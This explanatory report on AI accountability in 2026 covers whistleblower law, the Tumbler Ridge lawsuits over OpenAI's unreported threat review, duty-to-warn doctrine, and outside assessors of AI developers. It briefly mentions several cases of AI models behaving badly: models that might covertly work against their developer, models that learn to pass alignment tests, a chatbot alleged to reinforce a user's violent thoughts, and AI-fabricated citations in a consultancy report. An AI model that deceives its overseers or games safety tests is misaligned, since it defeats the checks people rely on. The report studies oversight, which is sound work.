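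SB 53 protects employees at advanced AI developers if their job includes responsibility for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not retaliate against them for reporting concerns to a manager, a colleague with power to investigate, the state attorney general or a federal authority. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The belief does not have to be correct. Once an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

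Large developers must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports, according to BillTrack50. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and must normally share reports with its officers and directors every quarter. A manager who overrules a reviewer therefore cannot keep a reported disagreement from the board, and directors will find it harder to claim later that they did not know about it.

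The protection would not cover many of the disagreements that arose in 2026. A reviewer who thought Anthropic should have told the Philadelphia police sooner would struggle to describe the false tip as a catastrophic risk. A reviewer whose warning about a faulty training environment was dismissed would have to explain how the fault could lead to mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. California's general whistleblower law may help a reviewer who reasonably believes the company broke some other law, but it does not protect one who only disagrees about risk.

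SB 53 also does not protect disclosures to journalists, and it covers only employees. A tester at an outside firm such as Irregular, which built the tests behind Anthropic's four incidents, might notice a problem first and have no protection under it. New York's general whistleblower law covers many independent contractors as well as employees, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken the law.

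## Flagged ChatGPT conversations before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI employees read a user's violent ChatGPT conversations. The company closed the account but did not tell the police. In February 2026 the user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The lawsuits that followed concern whether a company that reviews a threat must act on it.

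### What OpenAI has confirmed and what it disputes

OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canadian ministers about two weeks after the shooting. Software had flagged Van Rootselaar's account, and human reviewers considered whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned her but did not refer her to the police, because it did not identify "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral. She then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company found this account only after her name became public.

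The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) recounts the Wall Street Journal's report that about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations. Some recommended contacting the Canadian police, but company leaders overruled them. On 10 February Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school, then herself. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the town in a letter dated 23 April that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement".

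The victims' complaints go further than OpenAI's account, as NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* reports:

| Stage | What OpenAI has confirmed | What the complaints allege |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Software detected the account in June 2025 | The flag was for "gun violence activity and planning" |
| Human review | Reviewers considered a police referral | Investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police |
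| Decision | OpenAI banned the user and did not tell the police | The global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators, and Altman approved |
| Second account | OpenAI did not know about it until after the shooting | OpenAI failed to act when she returned |

The complaints allege that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, or someone under him made the decision. They allege this "on information and belief", meaning the lawyers think it is true but have no direct knowledge of it. Lehane is not a defendant. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part. He said that the investigators report to him and that public relations played no role. His denial, as NPR quotes it, does not address whether the investigators recommended a report.

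### The lawsuits and where they belong

| Filed in 2026 | Claimants | Court |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | The family of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old with a severe brain injury | British Columbia Supreme Court |
| 29 April | Seven injured victims and bereaved families, including Gebala's | US federal court, San Francisco |
| 2 September | Thirty students and staff who were at the school | US federal court, San Francisco |
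| 21 September | The government of British Columbia | US federal court, California |

The parents of a girl critically wounded in the shooting brought the first claim against OpenAI, according to The Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the September lawsuits on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

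OpenAI has asked the federal court to dismiss the victims' cases so that Canadian courts can hear them. It argues that the shooting raises questions about British Columbia's policing, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*), and that a California court could not subpoena much of the evidence on causation (MLex, 2026, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*). The province wants its own case to stay in California because it says the most important evidence, the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records, is in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*).

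Both sides have a point about the evidence, since the review records will show whether OpenAI was careless, and Canadian police and doctors can say whether a report would have prevented the shooting. *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981) helps OpenAI because it gives a foreign claimant's choice of a US court less weight than an American's. Under the same ruling, a judge should not normally keep a case just because foreign law is less generous.

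Where the case is heard could still make a large difference to the result. Canadian courts cap compensation for pain and suffering, and British Columbia's Apology Act prevents a court from treating an apology as evidence of fault. US federal courts have no such general rule, so the victims may be able to use Altman's letter only in California.

The federal judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, had apparently not ruled on the location by early December. On 3 December she ordered the release of the shooter's chat logs, which OpenAI had wanted to keep secret, with narrow redactions for material such as advice on making weapons (CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026)). OpenAI is also resisting an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about its policies and the shooter's use of its products (The Canadian Press'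 *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026)).

### When the law requires a warning

Neither California nor British Columbia imposes a general duty to rescue strangers or report planned crimes. Someone who overhears a threat on a bus can usually ignore it without becoming liable to the victim. The main exception is for people with a special relationship to the victim or the attacker.

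The leading case is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman whom the psychologist could readily identify. The psychologist asked campus police to detain him, but they let him go, and the head of psychiatry told the department to take no further action. Nobody warned the woman, and the student killed her two months later. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The court allowed the family's claim to proceed despite the head of psychiatry's instruction.

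The same court limited the duty in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). The county had released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood, and within a day he killed a five-year-old. The court found no duty to warn because the threat did not identify a victim. If the conversations OpenAI's reviewers read named no person or school, the company will probably rely on this case. The victims could reply that the authorities in *Thompson* already knew about the offender, whereas the police did not know what Van Rootselaar had told ChatGPT.

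Canadian law is less settled. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada held that party hosts owed no duty to someone injured by a drunk guest. But it recognised that a duty to act can arise when a defendant invites people into a risk that it created or controls, or runs a business with responsibilities to the public. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the court allowed a psychiatrist to reveal a man's plan to kill sex workers in one part of Vancouver, so a threat against a group can be specific enough to justify disclosure. The court permitted a warning but did not hold that the psychiatrist had to give one.

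The harm must also have been foreseeable. OpenAI's threshold does not determine whether it was, because a company can foresee violence it does not consider imminent. But a court should judge the reviewers only on what they could see in June 2025. The chat logs may include conversations from the second account, which OpenAI says it did not know about.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since loosened its reporting threshold and would now report the account. US federal rules generally stop claimants from using safety improvements made after an injury to prove negligence. But O'Leary dated the change to "several months" before her letter of 26 February, which would put it before the shooting. If so, the rule would not protect OpenAI, and the victims could also ask why it did not recheck accounts it had recently banned for violence.

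They would still have to prove causation. The police might have visited Van Rootselaar and found no grounds to act, or they might have taken steps that prevented the attack. The eight months between the ban and the shooting would have given the police time to intervene, but such a long gap makes it harder to know what would have happened.

### Whether hiring reviewers creates a duty

Someone with no duty to help can acquire one by starting to help. Under section 324A of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which California courts follow, anyone who takes on a service they should recognise as necessary to protect others must perform it with reasonable care. They are liable if their carelessness increased the danger, if they had taken over someone else's duty to the victim, or if the harm happened because someone relied on them.

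The victims can argue that OpenAI took on this service when it paid people to look for threats. In August 2025, after the ban but before the shooting, the company announced that a small trained team reviewed the conversations of users who intended to harm others, and that the team might refer imminent dangers to the police (heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*). Announcing such a team encourages the public to believe that someone is watching for potential killers.

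OpenAI can fairly answer that it said only that it might make a referral, and that it is unlikely anyone in Tumbler Ridge relied on the announcement. The review also left the police no worse informed than they would have been without it. The victims could respond that the ban increased the danger by alerting Van Rootselaar and pushing her to an account nobody was watching, but she could have opened another account at any time.

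The victims have a better argument from OpenAI's relationship with the user, because OpenAI could easily read what she wrote, cut off her access and identify her to the police. However, *Tarasoff* depended on a therapist's training and close contact with a patient, and an OpenAI reviewer doesn't treat or diagnose users. The California Supreme Court also held in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021) that the ability to prevent harm does not create a duty without a special relationship. A court would have to extend the law to find such a relationship between a chatbot company and each of its users.

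Besides the failure to warn, the families allege that ChatGPT was a defective product that reinforced the shooter's violent thoughts, according to NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). The rule that people need not rescue strangers does not protect a company whose own product contributed to the danger. Eric Goldman, a law professor, objects that such claims are really an attempt to regulate speech and that the cause of an atrocity is often unclear.

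### Whether liability would discourage companies from looking

If OpenAI had employed no reviewers, the victims could not accuse it of ignoring reviewers' advice. A rule that makes companies liable only for threats they have read would therefore give them a reason to read fewer conversations.

Screening content has exposed a company to liability before. In 1995 a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a defamatory post, partly because Prodigy screened what its users wrote. An earlier ruling had cleared a competitor that did not screen posts. Congress removed this penalty for moderation in 1996 with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act.

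Duties to warn may also change how people who make threats behave. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared US states and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn raised homicides by about 5 per cent, possibly because patients hid violent thoughts or therapists avoided dangerous patients. The estimate is uncertain because homicide rates change for many reasons. Chatbot users could similarly switch to models on their own computers, where no company reviews their conversations.

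However, a duty to report does not always stop companies from looking for what they must report. US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material once they know about it but does not require them to search for it. OpenAI searches anyway and, according to its *Trust & transparency*, made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. Recognising a known illegal image is much easier than judging whether somebody intends to kill, so companies may be less willing to search for threats.

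Lawmakers could reduce the problem by requiring companies to make a reasonable effort to look for threats, and by protecting companies that handle them carefully. California already does something similar for therapists. It limits their liability to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims, and protects therapists who make reasonable efforts to notify the victim and the police.

### The account that reviewers restored

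A woman alleges in *Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* that human reviewers reversed a correct safety decision. She sued in a California state court on 9 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). She says her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to write false psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients.

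OpenAI had closed the man's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. The complaint alleges that a human team reviewed the account the next day and restored it, although it contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and named people he was targeting. Doe also reported him. She says OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did nothing more. Police later arrested him, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. OpenAI said it was reviewing the complaint and had suspended the relevant accounts.

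If Doe can prove this, she has a stronger case on duty than the Tumbler Ridge victims. The conversations named targets, and her report told OpenAI who was in danger, so she largely avoids the problem in *Thompson*. She is also complaining about something OpenAI did, since restoring an account gives a dangerous user a tool back. Jurors may have little sympathy for reviewers who overruled a correct warning, judging by the experiments with radiologists.

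Reviewers should be able to restore flagged accounts, because software mistakenly flags novelists, worried parents and people asking about the news. But restoring an account after a flag this serious should require a written reason and a second person's check, just as closing a red-team finding should.

### How many innocent people a lower threshold would report

Most people who write about violence never commit any, so even accurate reviewers would report many harmless users. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot in a year and 50 of them are planning a serious attack. If software flags 40 of the planners and one in 1,000 of the other users, or about 500,000 people, reviewing the flagged cases at ten minutes each would take about 42 people working full time for a year.

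In an example with invented figures, reviewers using a strict threshold report to the police half of the flagged users who are planning violence and one in 1,000 of the harmless users. With a looser threshold, they report 90 per cent of those planning violence and one in 100 of the harmless users.

| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Planners reported | 20 | 36 |
| Harmless users reported | 500 | 5,000 |
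| Share of reports that are correct | 3.8% | 0.7% |

With the looser threshold, 16 more planners are identified and 4,500 more harmless people are reported, about 280 for each extra planner. Those extra reports might be acceptable if the police make discreet inquiries, but very harmful if they send armed officers to each address. Police who receive 140 reports for every real planner may also start to dismiss them, as Anthropic's reviewers dismissed valid warnings.

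According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, OpenAI has raised a similar concern that "over-enforcement" could harm young people if, for example, police arrived unannounced at their homes. This is a reason to be careful about referrals, but a weaker one when several trained reviewers have independently concluded that a threat is real.

### The privacy cost

Wider reporting would mean that more people read private conversations, including those of users who have done nothing wrong. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues that low reporting thresholds would encourage corporate surveillance and could expose users to unjustified police investigations. The same logic could be applied to emails and stored documents. Geist would instead require companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and how many reports they make to the police.

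In September 2026 two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled users about their privacy because "strangers" at outside companies read millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), threat reviewers have restricted access to user information, work in secure systems and must keep that information confidential.

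OpenAI therefore faces claims that it read too much of users' conversations and did too little about what it found. It could lose on both, because a company can fail to tell users who reads their conversations and also mishandle a threat that its reviewers find. Clear notice would help with the first problem, but it might make dangerous users more guarded.

### New thresholds and a Canadian bill

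OpenAI still refers cases to the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk" to others. Under the looser criteria O'Leary described, a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to refer the case. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, and OpenAI promised a direct contact for Canadian police. In March 2026 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked Altman to apply the changes to earlier cases. It was unclear whether OpenAI had agreed, according to Engadget's *Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols*.

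These changes are voluntary, so OpenAI can reverse them. Tim Marple, a former OpenAI investigator, wants laws that require companies to report violent threats. The California and New York laws on AI incidents cover catastrophic risks and would not have required a report about Van Rootselaar's account.

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026. The bill would require chatbot services to interrupt a conversation immediately if the user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service with a human available, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026). Penalties could reach C$10 million or 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, with larger fines for the most serious offences. Robert Diab, a law professor, expects the bill to make cases like these easier to argue because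 it would give AI companies defined legal duties (CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026)).

The bill would not require companies to report threats to the police. They would have to publish any procedure for doing so and disclose how often they use it, according to McCarthy Tétrault, a Canadian law firm. A new regulator could issue guidance on when to contact the police, according to GALA, a network of advertising lawyers. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* warns that vague duties and large fines would lead companies to monitor and report more than the law requires. But a company could also keep a high threshold for contacting the police, publish it and disclose that it rarely contacted them. A parliamentary committee was still hearing evidence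 on the bill in early December.

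## Outside assessors and auditors of AI developers

The people who read the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations worked for OpenAI, so its leaders could overrule them without anyone outside the company knowing. Outside assessors can make overruling reviewers in secret harder if they can see the evidence and publish their findings. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let several organisations examine their models and safety work on site. No profession sets standards for these assessors, and the closest model is financial auditing.

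### The standard for financial auditors

A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an outside auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal, writes the rules for auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its standard AS 1000, which applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2024, sets out the auditor's general duties, and other PCAOB and federal rules add detail.

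| Duty | What the auditor must do |
|---|---|
| Due professional care | Act with reasonable care, diligence and integrity |
| Professional scepticism | Keep a questioning mind and assess information critically |
| Sufficient evidence | Gather enough relevant and reliable evidence to support the opinion |
| Documentation | Record the work so that an experienced auditor who took no part in it can follow it |
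| Independence | Avoid financial, employment and business ties that could affect the auditor's judgement |

The evidence must provide "reasonable assurance", which means a high level of confidence but not certainty. An auditor can therefore miss a well-hidden fraud without breaching the standard.

The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years. It can fine or bar firms and individuals. In 39 per cent of the audits it inspected in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support the opinion, down from 46 per cent in 2023. Detailed rules and regular inspection have not made careful auditing routine, although the rate for all audits is probably lower because the PCAOB chooses many audits to inspect because they look risky.

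British regulators also discipline individuals. In 2023 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) fined KPMG £21 million over its audits of Carillion, a construction company that later collapsed. It fined the partner who led the audits £350,000 and excluded him from professional membership for ten years.

### Audit work done with AI

Auditors remain responsible for work they do with AI. For financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, PCAOB amendments require auditors who use software to analyse electronic records to check that the records are reliable and to investigate the items the software picks out. In 2024, audit firms told PCAOB staff that employees who use generative AI are responsible for the results and that supervisors review this work as they would any other.

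The FRC published guidance on AI in June 2025. It adds no new requirements, but explains what auditors should document, using the example of a tool that looks for unusual accounting entries. At the same time, the FRC reported that the six largest UK firms did not formally monitor how automated tools affected the quality of their audits. The firms could not say whether auditors catch more errors with AI than without it.

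Consultancy work has weaker safeguards, even at an accounting firm. Deloitte Australia charged the federal government about A$440,000 for a review of the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the government published the report in 2025, Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, noticed that it cited non-existent research and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version disclosing that it had used a generative AI model, and refunded the last instalment of its fee. The government department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

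Accountants must follow a general code of ethics when they do consulting work, but audit standards did not apply to this report and no audit regulator would have inspected it. The client's main remedy was to ask for its money back. The errors were discovered because an expert happened to read the report, which is less likely when a report concerns an AI developer's confidential tests.

### Access inside Anthropic and OpenAI

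On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Other evaluators have less access, and those on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need the company's approval to publish.

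In September, Sam Altman promised outside assessors employee-like access at OpenAI. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms at length. Several of the assessments concern alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
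| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can freely interview |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
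| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of alignment tests | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs, which it helps to monitor and debug | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that OpenAI's assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx adds that employees help assessors find what they have overlooked. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet.

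The time on site also varies. Apollo has four months and Transluce six weeks. Outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in originally had two days at OpenAI and eventually six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than human researchers. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident. A financial auditor in that position would have to check the agents' work or gather other evidence. If a client prevented this, the auditor would have to qualify the opinion or decline to give one.

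### Independence and the right to publish

A well-known weakness of financial auditing is that auditors depend on fees from the companies they audit. METR does not accept money from AI companies or donations from employees of the leading ones, although it uses a significant amount of free computing credit from developers. Developers still choose their assessors and can decline to invite a critical one back.

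Some of the other arrangements would probably break the independence rules for financial auditors. Goodfire is helping OpenAI to improve the same training runs it assesses, so it may be judging its own work. OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that thezvi cites. One of Anthropic's evaluators is owned by Accenture, a consultancy that formed a commercial partnership with Anthropic in 2025. These ties give readers less reason to trust a favourable result, though they do not prove that the assessments are biased, and both organisations may have useful expertise.

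Anthropic cannot veto what the embedded METR team publishes, though it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. These terms are considerably better than the earlier ones, under which Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes or redacted any part of it, although it did neither, as they disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

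OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The confirmation requirement prevents Apollo from publishing a misunderstanding as fact, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence from its own employees. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently dismissed argue that the arrangements make it easy for the company to hide things.

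### How METR questioned Anthropic's August report

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company reaches this threshold when it makes two years' worth of progress in one. Anthropic plans to have stronger security and closer internal monitoring by then. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said that progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2" and that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold.

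METR reviewed this claim with access to a private version of the report, unpublished test scores and interviews with staff. It worked on the wider assessment from 12 August to 29 October, under an arrangement separate from the embedded team's. The estimates below come from Rodriguez and from Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's August report | "less than a factor of 2" |
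| METR's calculation from Anthropic's private figures | 1.97 |
| Anthropic's technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, October, using Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9 (95 per cent interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, October, using all its evidence | About 2 (plausible range: 1.3 to 3) |

Anthropic's statement was literally true, because 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader could not have known that the figure was only 1.5 per cent below the threshold. The October interval extends well above and below 2, and if the August figure was similarly uncertain, nobody could tell from the data which side of the threshold Anthropic was on. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed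 the early-warning threshold.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because employees had answered with little thought, and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. A financial auditor should treat unsupported claims from a client's staff the same way.

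The result also depends on what the threshold counts. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. If overall progress has doubled, AI's share of the increase is:

1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8

A threshold that counts all progress would then have been reached, but not one that counts only AI's contribution. The philosopher Toby Ord also advises caution, because one of Anthropic's models came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, he estimates from the published test scores that progress is about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR relied mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic redacted.

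Outsiders cannot settle this argument. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

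Financial auditors also keep their working papers from the public, but a PCAOB inspector can read them and decide whether the evidence supports the opinion. METR has no such inspector, but it partly makes up for this by describing what it saw. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about an earlier Anthropic report, lists five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

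Anthropic later said in a filing for its planned share listing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. METR's review may have contributed to this, but METR could not have forced Anthropic to correct the August report. A financial auditor, by contrast, can refuse to approve misleading accounts, which can prevent a listed company from meeting its legal duty to file audited accounts.

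### Audits that developers will have to arrange

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require large developers of the most advanced AI to have annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors will not have an established professional regulator like the PCAOB, so a developer could comply by hiring a lenient auditor unless the state sets and enforces strict requirements.

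The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, as Reuters reported on 3 December. OpenAI presents its four assessments as support for its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The January standards could help by giving auditors something definite to check. But an auditor hired in December will start work before the standards exist, and a company can comply with a control even if that control is weak.

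The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific about the people who evaluate models that pose systemic risks. It suggests that suitable qualifications include a relevant doctorate, experience of designing a widely used evaluation method, or three years' work in a relevant field. Evaluators should have enough staff, computing power and access to the model, and the code gives 20 business days as an example of a reasonable time for most evaluations. Companies must use independent outside evaluators as well as their own, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they searched for qualified evaluators and could not find any.

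Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined. But the AI Act requires all developers of these models to evaluate them, and the European Commission can fine a developer that breaches this duty up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| | Is it binding on the developer? | Who can act against the developer? | Who can discipline a careless auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
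| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, with audits from 2028 | The state | No specialist regulator |
| White House Accord | No | Nobody, under the Accord itself | Nobody, under the Accord itself |
| EU code | Only the AI Act duties behind it | The European Commission | Nobody, under the code itself |

### Who could sue a careless AI auditor

A developer can sue an auditor it hired for breach of contract, but it has little reason to complain about an overly favourable audit. Other people may struggle to sue. In *Ultramares v Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that auditors were not liable for ordinary negligence to a lender who had relied on their work, because such liability could extend to an unlimited number of people. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty to an investor who relied on its accounts to buy shares.

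Those cases concerned financial loss. Someone physically injured by an AI system might instead rely on section 324A of the *Restatement*, the rule about careless protective services that the Tumbler Ridge victims could use against OpenAI. The strongest claim would be against an auditor who carelessly approved a safeguard that the developer relied on when it released the model. The victim would still have to prove that a careful audit would have found the weakness and that the developer would have fixed it.

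Investors may have a stronger claim when an AI company sells shares to the public. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, experts who agree to be named as having certified part of the offering document can be liable if that part is misleading, unless they prove they investigated reasonably. The rule could cover an AI auditor because it is not limited to accountants. It would not cover METR merely because Anthropic gave METR access before listing its shares.

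### Whether assessors can have a professional standard yet

Several proposals would make AI evaluation more like a profession. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji et al., 2022) recommends accrediting auditors and creating a board to oversee them. The UK government's 2025 roadmap for AI assurance favours starting with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills assessors need, which could lead to professional certification. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, so that readers can distinguish a short review with limited access from continuous checks that could detect deception by the company.

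California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some protection from injury claims. The protection would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but also made certifiers' mistakes more harmful. If a carelessly issued certificate protected the developer, a victim who also could not sue the certifier might receive no compensation.

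Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field is ready for auditing. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and a good score on an alignment test may show only that training taught the model to pass such tests. Companies also do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could verify, whereas a financial auditor compares accounts with accepted accounting rules.

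This objection is strong against licences that would certify a model as safe. A regulator could not say how much evidence is enough, and an early rulebook might force assessors to keep using tests that models have learned to pass. A court would also struggle to identify the ordinary practice of competent assessors when so few organisations do the work.

The objection is weaker against rules about how assessors behave. An assessor can disclose conflicts of interest, preserve evidence, report missing access and explain how redactions affect the conclusions, even if nobody knows the best test for misalignment. Most duties in AS 1000 are of this kind. METR's review of the August report also shows that an assessor can check a specific claim when the developer has stated a threshold in advance. Regulators could therefore discipline assessors for concealing a conflict or claiming more than their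 evidence supports, without prescribing which tests they use. To do this, regulators would need the power to inspect the unredacted evidence, which the Accord does not give them.
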